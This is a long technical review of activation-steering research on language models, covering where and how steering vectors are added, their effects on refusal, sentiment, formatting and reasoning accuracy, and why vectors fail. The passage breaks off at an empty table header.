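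Longer prompts and more steered tokens add conditions, and in OLMo 3 7B they tended to produce larger errors. The theorem also assumes all other activations stay fixed and covers one head at a time, so it doesn't imply that a steered model and a prompted model will write the same text.

Another option is to keep the existing tokens as they are and insert an extra one, whose input vector an experimenter has trained to produce a behaviour. If a reader gives this learned steering token a share π of its attention, the head's output becomes

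o′ = (1 − π) o + π u_s

where u_s is the new token's value. Each reader can attend to the steering token or ignore it, and the original words keep their own keys and values. The token also passes through all the layers in a column of its own. In exchange, it needs training and takes attention away from the rest of the text, while a difference-of-means vector needs only recorded activations.

### Prefix Steering

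Prefix Steering, the practical method in *One Token Can Be Enough*, uses an ordinary difference-of-means vector instead of the tailored displacement r. It adds this vector only at the last prompt token, or at that token and the next few.

The paper tests spans of one and five tokens on four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks concern refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. In the other two, the model solves a mathematics problem and gives its final answer either inside a LaTeX box or in plain text. For each setting, the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of general ability.

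Steering a short span of tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every output token and reduced accuracy less. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one but reduced accuracy more, and steering every token still had the strongest effect in some settings. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain answers. The models may already tend to box mathematical answers, in which case a prompt for plain text has to counteract that tendency.

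The design may favour short spans because the researchers computed each vector from activations at the last prompt token. Prefix Steering adds the vector at that same token, so the vector may fit it better than the output tokens that full steering also edits. The comparison is also rough. The researchers tried only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so the best strength for a given span could fall between two of them.

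### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch between vector and placement by training a separate vector for each placement. They trained the vector's strength along with its direction, so they didn't have to retune the strength for every concept. They added the vector only to the prompt, usually to a few tokens at its start and end.

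The vectors were meant to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2. The table gives the best scores over ten concepts per model.

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
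|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

Steering four prompt tokens, split between the two ends of the prompt, worked better than both kinds of global steering. Steering the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly in every model, but made the output less relevant and less fluent. This fits the low breaking strength that Gao and colleagues found when steering the whole prompt.

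Prompt-only steering also did better on a larger benchmark, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. Prompt-only vectors scored 0.76, 0.86 and 1.05 on the three models, compared with 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92 for vectors trained to act on the whole text.

The choice of tokens had a much larger effect on arithmetic. On a small set of school mathematics problems, the unsteered models answered 79%, 93% and 97% correctly. Steering the whole text cut accuracy to 10.7%, 8.6% and 6.6%, while steering four prompt tokens cut it to 50.5%, 68.4% and 78.2%. None of these vectors were related to arithmetic, so a vector meant to change the subject of a text can easily disrupt the model's reasoning.

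In the two smaller models, part of the difference may reflect weaker steering. The mathematics prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and steering four tokens expressed the concept less well there. Its overall steering scores on these prompts were 0.36 and 0.49, against 0.66 and 0.64 for steering the whole text. In Qwen, prompt-only steering had both the higher steering score (1.04 against 0.75) and the higher accuracy. Full steering remained the most effective when the user's request told the model to avoid the concept.

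Bao and colleagues argue that the best steering direction for the whole text differs from the best one for a few prompt tokens, so a vector made for the whole text can't simply be moved to those tokens. Comparing placements with a single vector may therefore show only which placement suits that vector.

### How a written instruction distributes its effect

Except for the rules that choose tokens by their activations, all these methods fix the edited positions in advance or choose them at random. Each method also steers every edited token with the same strength, whereas the effect of a written instruction varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* measured this variation by first recording a model's answer under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. It then ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token. The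 difference is the shift that the instruction causes at that token.

In Llama-3.2-3B, these shifts were large at sentence boundaries and at branching points, where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, and small at many other tokens. A constant steering vector would not reproduce them, because it adds a shift of the same direction and length at every token.

The paper therefore replaces the constant strength with one computed from the activation:

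h′ = h + α ReLU(w·h + b) z

Here z is the steering direction. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so some tokens receive no steering. Training adjusts w, b and z so that the steered activations resemble those of a prompted model.

The researchers compared this method with constant vectors on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The table shows the average trait score when the steering strength was set to give a coherence score of 80. Both scores are out of 100. All the vectors acted at a single layer.

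| Model | Difference of means, constant strength | Trained vector, constant strength | Trained vector, strength set per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.1 | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.3 |

Both trained versions used the same objective, so the gain of about 10 to 12 points comes from letting the strength vary. The gain mostly disappeared when the researchers steered at every layer. In that setting, with the strength set to match the coherence of prompted answers, constant vectors scored 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6, and varying ones scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9.

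Adding the same vector at every token may work as well as it does because the model's later layers concentrate its effect at the tokens that matter for the behaviour. After a constant vector was added at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the shifts at layer 26 had begun to resemble the uneven pattern that an instruction produces.

Per-token strength made a larger difference for formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into sections. At a single layer, constant vectors achieved the format in 11–19% of answers across four models, little better than no steering in three of them. Varying the strength by token raised this to 55–66%. But the constant vectors left coherence almost unchanged, so they may have been too weak. Constant vectors at every layer reached 37–69%. A constant strength therefore makes formatting harder to achieve, but not impossible.

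### A lasting state or the first few words

Brief steering could affect later text in two ways. First, a model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and reads them again for each new word, so an edited token can influence text hundreds of words later. Second, if steering changes the opening words, the model may continue in a similar way because of what it has already written. *One Token Can Be Enough* gives both explanations but says its experiments can't distinguish between them.

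Its example of a refusal fits the second explanation. After an edit at the last prompt token, OLMo 3 7B began its reply to a request for drug synthesis instructions with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. An unsteered model might well have refused too if its reply had started with "Sorry". Eshraghi and colleagues' toxicity results are also compatible with this explanation, since steering beyond the first 32 tokens had almost no further effect.

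The results on the mathematics tasks are harder to explain by opening words alone. The format matters only at the end of the solution, possibly after long reasoning, and the first words may not indicate what it will be. This suggests a lasting state but doesn't prove it, because an early change in notation could carry through to the last line. The "lightning" experiment on Claude is separate evidence that a state can last without showing in the text.

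Fear seems to need continued steering, whichever explanation is right. One way to describe this is with the feedback model in *Right Token, Right Time*, which assumes that each token keeps a fraction φ of the previous token's alignment with the target and that steering a token adds an amount g to the next token's alignment. After k further tokens, gφ^k remains. If φ were 0.9, only 12% of g would be left after 20 tokens. Fear may fade in this way, while a decision to refuse sustains itself once the model has made it.

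Swapping the opening words between steered and unsteered runs would distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could give the unsteered model the first 20 words of a steered answer and see whether it continues in the steered style. The reverse test would keep the edit at the last prompt token but force the model to start with the first 20 words of an unsteered answer. If the opening words alone cause the effect, any placement that changes them should work. If the stored activations cause it, the edit has to be at a token that the model still attends to when the behaviour should appear.

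## Steering while the model writes out its reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an experimenter can add a vector at any of them. Changing the style of this text, such as its length or language, doesn't necessarily affect whether the conclusion is correct. A model also doesn't always compute its answer in the written steps. In *MicroLens*, a lens could decode Gemma's answer before the model had written out the steps.

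Higher accuracy under steering doesn't prove that the model reasoned better. Steering may instead have supplied an opening word that starts a more reliable routine, or stopped the model from repeating itself until it reached the token limit. Researchers can test for the first effect by giving the unsteered model the same opening word, and for the second by counting unfinished answers and changing how the model samples tokens.

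### Backtracking and doubt

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied the R1-Distill models in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. These are small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained to reason like its much larger R1. Five of them averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The R1-Distill models also used a larger share of their sentences to express uncertainty, test examples and backtrack (drop one approach to try another).

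Venhoff and colleagues collected written reasoning on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages that showed each behaviour. To make a vector for a behaviour, they averaged the activations over its passages and subtracted the overall average. They started each passage one token before the behaviour so that the vector would also capture the model's switch to it.

They then added or subtracted the vectors in three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of the text that showed the behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share.

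This is good evidence that a vector can change how a model reasons. We can learn little from it about correctness, because a model can backtrack out of a correct approach as well as an incorrect one. The answers also stopped at 1,000 tokens, so extra backtracking may have left less room to finish. The test didn't compare positions, so we can't tell whether steering only at the turning points would have been enough.

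### Setting the length before the reasoning starts

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this length is largely predictable before the model writes anything. They trained a linear predictor on the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning. In R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, the predicted number of reasoning tokens correlated with the actual number at above 0.8.

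They then compared mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, subtracting the average activation at the easiest level from the average at each of the four harder levels. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were longer for harder problems. The model therefore seems to represent how much reasoning a problem needs by how far its activation lies along one direction.

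Adding the average of these vectors usually lengthened the reasoning, and subtracting it shortened the reasoning, while the final answer stayed about the same length. The table shows the effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Steering strength | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 266 | 17.4% |
| −0.1 | 1,613 | 19.1% |
| 0 | 5,881 | 55.8% |
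| 0.1 | 6,810 | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 7,274 | 54.3% |

Cutting the reasoning short sharply reduced accuracy. The lowest scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of the shortest outputs probably contained no usable answer. A little extra reasoning improved accuracy, but adding more did not.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern on a test of predicting what code will output. Shortening its output from 4,682 to 1,972 tokens raised accuracy from 8.7% to 26.3%, and lengthening it to 10,482 lowered accuracy to 0.8%. Sheng and colleagues found that in very long answers, this model tended to stop following its instructions or run out of space. The gain from steering therefore seems to come from finishing the task as instructed rather than from better inferences.

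Moderate positive steering raised average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain on a single set was 5.8 points, for the 14-billion-parameter model on a 2024 competition. The competition has 30 problems and the model tried each one eight times, so this gain equals 14 more correct answers in 240 attempts.

The vector works partly by lowering the score of the marker that ends the reasoning, but it also has other effects. When Sheng and colleagues doubled this marker's score directly in the 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning shrank from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, the final answer grew from 386 to 5,795, and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Promoting the marker alone moved the work into the final answer without shortening the text overall.

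Sheng and colleagues computed the vector at one token, the opening marker, but added it at every position and layer. Their results show that the direction controls the length of the reasoning, but not that the model reads a plan from the marker. Adding the vector only at the marker would test whether it does.

### Editing the blank lines between steps

Reasoning models often separate their steps with blank lines. SEAL, a method for making reasoning more concise, adds a vector only at these lines. To build the vector, it sorts the steps into those that carry out the work and those that reflect on it or switch approach. The vector is the average activation of the working steps minus that of the reflecting and switching steps.

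*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlowSteer, which keeps SEAL's layer and positions but replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network. The network moves each activation by an amount and in a direction that depend on the activation's starting value, so FlowSteer is not strictly additive steering. Because the two methods steer at the same layer and positions, any difference in their results comes from how they change the activations.

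They compared both methods with the unsteered model on four sets of mathematics problems and one of coding problems. The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | SEAL | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.2% (6,936) | 56.5% (5,341) | 58.0% (5,083) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.5% (5,327) | 73.1% (4,605) | 74.5% (4,181) |
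| QwQ-32B | 81.4% (5,446) | 82.4% (5,072) | 87.1% (4,922) |

The steered models wrote less and were right more often, which looks like better reasoning. But the lengths of the incorrect answers suggest another explanation. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the unsteered 1.5-billion-parameter model got 66.6% right. Its correct answers averaged 2,390 tokens and all its answers together averaged 4,785, so its incorrect answers must have averaged

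(4,785 − 0.666 × 2,390) / 0.334 ≈ 9,560 tokens

The limit was 10,000 tokens, so most of the incorrect answers must have reached it or come close. By the same calculation, incorrect answers averaged about 7,470 tokens with SEAL and 6,690 with FlowSteer.

Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and can make a reasoning model repeat itself endlessly. Sheng and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice to prevent this by sampling tokens with some randomness. Without steering, the same model scored 82.8% on MATH500 with sampling, more than with greedy decoding and either SEAL (78.2%) or FlowSteer (79.6%). The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% with sampling, compared with 87.0% with greedy decoding alone and 90.2% with either SEAL or FlowSteer.

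The comparison isn't exact, because Sheng and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens. Still, much of the gain in the smallest model probably comes from removing loops, which a different sampling rule also does.

This explanation fits the largest model less well. On the 2024 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 63.3% with greedy decoding, 65.4% with sampling and 76.7% with FlowSteer. SEAL, which adds a fixed vector, scored 60.0%. But Li and colleagues ran the test once, and FlowSteer's gain over greedy decoding is four more problems out of 30.

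A blank line is a sensible place to influence whether the model rechecks its work, because the model has just finished one step and is about to choose the next. But SEAL and FlowSteer both steer at blank lines, so comparing them doesn't show that blank lines work better than other tokens.

### Reasoning in Chinese

Language is another aspect of how a model reasons. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) recorded activations for matching sentences in two languages and found the main axis of variation that best separated them. In most experiments, Srivastav steered the last prompt token and every generated token.

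Adding the Chinese direction at one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B made 99.4% of the characters in its answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same size. Srivastav then gave this model 200 school science questions from ARC-Easy.

| Condition | Answers with Chinese reasoning | Answers in a valid format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
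| Instruction to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate steering changed the language almost every time and lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Most of that drop may be due to formatting. The model gave a valid final answer to 174 of the questions, and 161 of those answers (92.5%) were correct.

That figure doesn't quite show that the reasoning was unharmed, because the 26 questions without a valid answer may have been harder than the rest. The unsteered model got 184 of the 200 right, including at least 158 of the other 174 and possibly all of them. Steering therefore reduced the number of correct answers on those 174 by at most 13, and possibly not at all.

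In the experiment, steering changed how the model wrote out its reasoning but left most of its conclusions the same. However, the model may be able to answer questions this easy without using its written steps, so the result may not hold for problems that depend on them.

### A direction for being on the right track

If a model represents whether its reasoning is going well, adding the direction for "going well" might make it reason better. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues tested this idea in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) with ChainSearch, an arithmetic task based on the numbers game in the TV show *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. For example, 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 can make 425, because 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425.

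The model writes each calculation, followed by the list of remaining numbers. Together, these are called a state transition. When an attempt fails, the model writes a marker that means "back" and restores an earlier list. The model ends with an expression such as (10 × 50) − 75.

Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with four layers and 3 million parameters from scratch, first on about 7 million exploratory examples and then on about 800,000 worked solutions. The model reached the target in 71% of test problems. Because it is small, they could test far more layers, components and positions than would be practical in a large model.

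They labeled the activations by whether the final expression was correct and by whether the target was still reachable from the current list without going back. The second label can change several times within one solution.

At least one published example of the reachability label is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues describe the list 3, 10, 10, 50, 450 as a dead end for 425, but 450 − (3 × 50/10 + 10) = 425. If the actual labels contain similar errors, the reachability directions are less reliable than they appear. The labels for final answers don't have this problem, because checking them only requires evaluating an expression.

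Nwadike and colleagues built three kinds of direction. The first was the weights of a linear classifier that separated correct from incorrect cases, and the second was the difference of means. For the third, which they call direct optimisation, they kept the model fixed and trained a vector to make a valid final expression more likely. They computed these directions at meaningful tokens, such as the operands, the operator, the result and the end of the new list.

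By the end of a solution, the classifiers ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about 94% of the time, and they did better than chance even near the beginning.

Steering with the directions didn't reliably help. In tests of 256 problems each, adding the difference of means to attention heads corrected five answers and spoiled four. Direct optimisation corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 available heads with the classifier's direction corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering heads chosen for how well they separated the two groups worked no better than steering random heads, and reversing the direction made no consistent difference.

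Another experiment varied how often the steering occurred, with 512 problems for each setting:

- once, before the first state transition
- before every state transition
- before every transition and also after each new or restored list.

More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly from correct to incorrect. The largest increases came from steering at several kinds of position. Random disturbance may explain part of this, because the model starts with about two and a half correct answers for every incorrect one, so there are more answers to spoil than to correct.

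The vectors also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so they did have an effect. With 256 problems, a gain of one or two points would be too small to detect, but a gain of five points, or about 13 more correct answers, would probably have shown up.

### Why that direction may fail

A vector for "going well" doesn't specify which numbers to combine. The California vector gives a model a particular premise to reason from, but the right move in ChainSearch depends on the six numbers and the target, so it differs for almost every problem. A single fixed direction can't encode all those moves, wherever the experimenter adds it.

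The failure therefore doesn't count against the claim about workspace roles, but it shows that choosing a token where correctness is readable isn't enough. A closer test would take a number the model has just written, replace it with another in the activations at that token, and check whether the next calculation uses the new number.

The way the third kind of direction was trained may also explain part of the failure. During direct optimisation, the model read a solution it had already written, and the vector was trained to favour a valid expression at the end. In the steering test, the model had to write a new solution with the vector in place, and a vector that is good at changing the last line may not improve the search that leads to it.

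### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model writes whole solutions with the vector added during training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors this way on math problems. A program checks the answers, and training adjusts the vector to make correct solutions more likely. The paper trained a vector for one layer at a time, added it at every token, and left the model's weights unchanged.

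Most of these vectors raised accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding only the last layer's vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and a fully trained one, averaged over six sets of math problems. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only change the scores for the next token, not an inference inside the model.

The vector raised the score of "To" more than that of any other word, mostly at the first token of the answer. The researchers then added "To" to the end of the prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Presumably "To" leads the model to write a sentence that sets out a method, such as "To solve this problem, we need to...".

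In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector gave a smaller gain and mainly promoted "Step". With greedy decoding, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps disturbing the words that come after "Step".

In these tests, the experimenter adds the vector at every position, but most of its effect occurs at one, possibly because the model is more responsive there. At the start of an answer, several openings are plausible, so a small push can decide between them. As in Prefix Steering, this early choice influences the whole solution.

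The vector at the second-to-last layer gave a larger gain, and "To" accounts for less of it. In Qwen, more than half of the gain remained when the vector skipped the attention part of the final layer and entered only its feedforward part. This vector also promoted line breaks, the symbol that starts a Python comment, and words such as "calculations" in place of "solution". These changes in manner happen to improve correctness, possibly because they keep the model working instead of ending too early.

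Vectors at earlier layers can influence more of the model's computation. By the top of the model, the shifts they caused were similar to one another, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the shift from the last-layer vector was only about 0.21. Their gains therefore can't come only from the same push towards "To" that the last-layer vector produces.

Part of the gains may come from making the model less random. In the main tests, which sampled words with full randomness, no single-layer vector matched a set of vectors trained at all layers. With greedy decoding, several did. The researchers suggest that a single vector can act on the right mechanism but can't concentrate the probabilities enough by itself. It is unknown whether any of the vectors also improves individual inferences. Researchers could test this by giving the steered and unsteered models the same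 first half of a solution and comparing the next step.

### Judging an argument by its form

A model may reject a valid argument because its conclusion sounds false. For example, if all things with fins live in the desert and dolphins have fins, it follows that dolphins live in the desert. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tried to make models judge such arguments by their form alone.

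They paired each argument with a version that replaced the nouns with letters, as in "All X need Y". They then trained a small network for each steered layer. The network receives the activation at the last token of the ordinary argument and predicts a target â that resembles an activation from an abstract argument. On a second pass, they blended this target into the tokens of the argument at several middle layers:

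h′_t = (1 − α_t) h_t + α_t â

The weight α_t is zero for the instructions and rises steadily from the start of the argument to the end, so the strongest edit is at the last token. All the edits are in the prompt. The target depends on the input, unlike a fixed steering vector.

Maraia and colleagues measured the effect of content by comparing accuracy on arguments where validity and plausibility agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. They then multiplied overall accuracy by one minus the gap. In English, the average score across six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100, and Mistral-7B's score rose from 30.2 to 96.1. Asking Mistral-7B to write out its reasoning raised its score only to 34.3, so doing this did little to remove the bias.

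The models only had to judge whether an argument was valid, and the edits came before the answer, so loops in a long solution or a helpful opening phrase are unlikely to explain the result. But the edit may supply the verdict itself. In training, Maraia and colleagues pulled each prediction towards an abstract argument with the same validity and pushed it away from one with the opposite validity, using only abstract arguments that the model had judged correctly. The small network could therefore learn to recognise validity and encode "valid" or "invalid" in the activations.

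The results give some support to this explanation. In English, all six steered models were 4–17% more accurate on ordinary arguments than the unsteered models were on the abstract versions. If steering only made a model ignore the nouns, we would expect the two accuracies to match. On a general exam, steering lowered accuracy even in formal logic and abstract algebra, though less than in factual subjects.

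Still, the network can detect validity only if the activation already contains information about it. The method also worked in nine languages the network was not trained on, although gains were smaller in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The original models therefore seem to represent something about the form of an argument that they often fail to use. To test whether steering improves the inference, one could prompt the steered model to write an argument's conclusion instead of only judging whether the argument is valid.

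### Amplifying a logical subspace

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for directions shared by natural-language and symbolic proofs. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each proof and used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two sets of data that vary together. In the main setting, this gave a 32-dimensional subspace.

They then steered the reasoning at a single layer, at every token the model generated but not in the prompt. If Ph is the part of the activation h that lies in the subspace, the edit is

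h′ = h + λ ‖h‖ Ph / ‖Ph‖

The method thus pushes each token along its own direction in the subspace. The length of the push depends on the size of the whole activation, so even a token with a very small component in the subspace gets a full-sized push. The method also differs from adding a fixed vector because it amplifies what is already in the subspace and doesn't introduce a chosen concept.

Steering raised accuracy over unsteered greedy decoding by 1.6 to 11.0 points in all 20 combinations of five models and four logic tests. The largest gain was for Phi-3-mini on PrOntoQA, a set of questions about invented categories, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 70.6%. A majority vote over three sampled solutions gave 70.2%. Putting three worked examples in the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 20 combinations, sometimes by a wide margin. On one test, Phi-3-mini scored 51.1% without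 help, 56.1% with steering and 73.9% with examples.

These consistent gains are the most promising evidence here that steering every step can improve conclusions, but their cause is uncertain. The steered models used more connecting words, such as "since" and "so", and fewer verbs such as "think" and "assume". They may have reasoned more strictly, or steering may only have changed their style in a way that leads to better habits, as "To" does in Qwen.

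Less repetition could also explain some of the gain. As in the tests of SEAL, the models used greedy decoding, and an answer counted as incorrect if it didn't arrive within 1,024 tokens, so steering may have helped partly by letting more solutions finish in time. Fang and colleagues also found that accuracy on PrOntoQA rose from 87.2% to 93.2% in Qwen3-4B, a model trained for reasoning. Repeating the tests with a longer limit, and separately scoring the questions that the model finishes both with and without steering, would show how much of the improvement comes from better inferences.

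## Other reasons an added vector fails, and the tests that separate them

An added vector can fail even at a token from which the model reads the concept, as the swaps did in Gemma's opposites task, so a single failure is weak evidence that the token is the wrong one. Suppose a vector works half the time at the right token and never at a wrong one, and a given token is equally likely to be right or wrong. One failure then lowers the chance that the token is right only from one half to one third.

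### Directions that detect a concept but don't control it

Training a linear classifier, or probe, to detect a concept doesn't favour directions that affect later layers. Shafran and Geva compared directions by their capacity to change the output and found that difference-of-means directions had 90% more than random ones, while ordinary probe directions had only 38% more.

Their causal probes are restricted to directions that affect the output. For a small step along v, the capacity is

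√(vᵀGv),  with G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where J is again the Jacobian from the activation to the logits and p the next-word probabilities. Shafran and Geva averaged G over a concept's example texts, and over the current prediction and the next seven. They kept the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, then trained a probe as usual but projected it back into that subspace after every training step.

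The causal probes' directions, when added at every generated token, steered better than those of ordinary probes, with median gains of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. The causal probes were only slightly less accurate at detecting the concept, at 90.4% versus 93.8%. A probe can therefore detect a concept very well and still provide a poor steering vector. But causal probes often did no better than a plain difference of means, so the gain is mainly a reason not to steer with an ordinary probe.

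Some vectors have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for five concepts, such as wealth-seeking and refusal, from the outputs of individual attention heads in three models. They tested vectors that were good at separating answers that showed the concept from answers that didn't. For every combination of model and concept, they found three that suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), yet adding it made the model steadily less likely to choose them.

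Torop and colleagues picked the strongest cases, so these 45 vectors don't show how common the problem is. They also predicted the problem without generating text, by steering one head and measuring whether later heads moved towards or away from the concept along their own vectors. The sign of the average shift correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors as normal or inverted.

They then used this test to correct inference-time intervention, an established method that steers many heads at once. Reversing the heads with a negative score improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Some heads had probably been counteracting the others, which could make a vector appear to have no effect. The study doesn't show that vectors added to the residual stream behave the same way, but trying both signs takes little effort.

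### Building the vector from the wrong tokens

A vector can also fail because of the tokens used to compute it. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied these source tokens in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, but always added the vector during generation. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of task: mentioning an object, adopting a style, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the intended behaviour and remained readable. For each set of source tokens, they searched over layers and strengths and reported the best result.

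| Text used to build the vector | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token before the answer, where the model is about to show the behaviour. Taking them from the last token after the answer instead roughly halved the success rate. All the edits were at answer tokens, yet vectors built only from answers did worst, so a better match between the source tokens and the edited ones can't explain the difference.

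Ye and colleagues conclude that a good token from which to take a steering vector is one at which the model is about to begin or continue the behaviour. Vectors averaged over an instruction, question and answer may work because the model is also preparing to continue in the same style at some answer tokens. When they removed the main direction found just before answers from these averaged vectors, success fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma, from 0.23 to 0.15 in Llama and from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen.

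They also tested 16 tasks in which the model completes a relation, such as giving a word's opposite. Vectors taken just before the answer again worked much better than vectors taken from text that included the answer. But the vectors differed in more than position. The weaker ones were averages over all tokens, from prompts such as the word "big" alone, answered by "small", while the stronger ones came from a single token after an instruction, worked examples or both.

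An activation just before an answer also contains information about the question and the format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation produced by a prompt with the same final question and opening of the answer, but without the instruction or examples. With averaged vectors, switching from an ordinary contrasting prompt to this one raised success from 0.60 to 0.86 in Gemma, from 0.35 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.58 to 0.73 in Qwen.

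All these tasks concern what the model writes, not an unstated premise such as Texas. A California vector might similarly work better if it is extracted from tokens where the model is about to use California, but the study doesn't test this.

Computing a vector from the wrong source can hide an effect completely. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction that separates text activations from image activations in models trained on both. In most of the models, removing it damaged answers to written spatial questions, such as following directions on a grid, more than answers to logic questions.

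Chameleon-30B seemed to be an exception until Zhang and colleagues recomputed the direction from real images, processed by the model's own image tokenizer. Removing this new direction in the middle layers lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 33 points relative to the logic task. The earlier direction, computed from the model's table of input vectors or from artificial image tokens, had no such effect in 19 combinations of layers and strengths. The earlier and new directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6.

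### A concept the model already uses fully

The same study shows that adding a direction can do nothing even where the model depends on it. Zhang and colleagues compared three edits, with v as a unit-length direction:

- removal: h′ = h − (h·v)v
- amplification: h′ = h + β(h·v)v
- addition: h′ = h + βv

At layer 8 of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction cut accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82.2% to 6.5% and left accuracy on a logic task about the same. Neither amplifying nor adding the direction changed accuracy on any task by more than 1.2 points. An experimenter who had tried only adding it might have concluded that the layer or direction was irrelevant.

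Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses this direction about as much as it can, so more of it doesn't help. They also suggest that the useful information lies in how the amount of the direction varies from token to token. If token j contains an amount c_j of the direction, removal changes it to 0, amplification to (1 + β)c_j, and addition to c_j + β. Addition therefore leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, while removal eliminates them.

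These explanations are plausible but unproven. Additive strengths of 0.5 to 10 may have been too small, and the remaining errors on the task may have been unrelated to this direction. The comparison also covers only one model and one layer. In Chameleon-7B, steering over several early layers instead lowered accuracy on the spatial and logic tasks, by 4.7 points on both at a strength of 0.3 and by 24.0 and 9.3 points, respectively, at 0.5.

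Saturation is easy to recognise in a two-hop question. Adding California at "Oakland" should leave the answer as "Sacramento", because the model already represents California there. Testing whether the model uses that representation requires removing or replacing it.

### A distinction the decision may not depend on

A model can represent a distinction without using it in a given decision. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with the realization effect, the finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss than after one they have settled.

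Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was open or settled. At layer 18, they subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. This direction ranked the two prompts correctly in 91% of 756 new pairs, and in 81% of the 324 pairs that asked the model to make a decision.

They then added the direction at the last token of those 648 decision prompts, which asked the model to name a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive strengths push towards "settled". The median change in both answers was zero at every strength.

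| Strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level |
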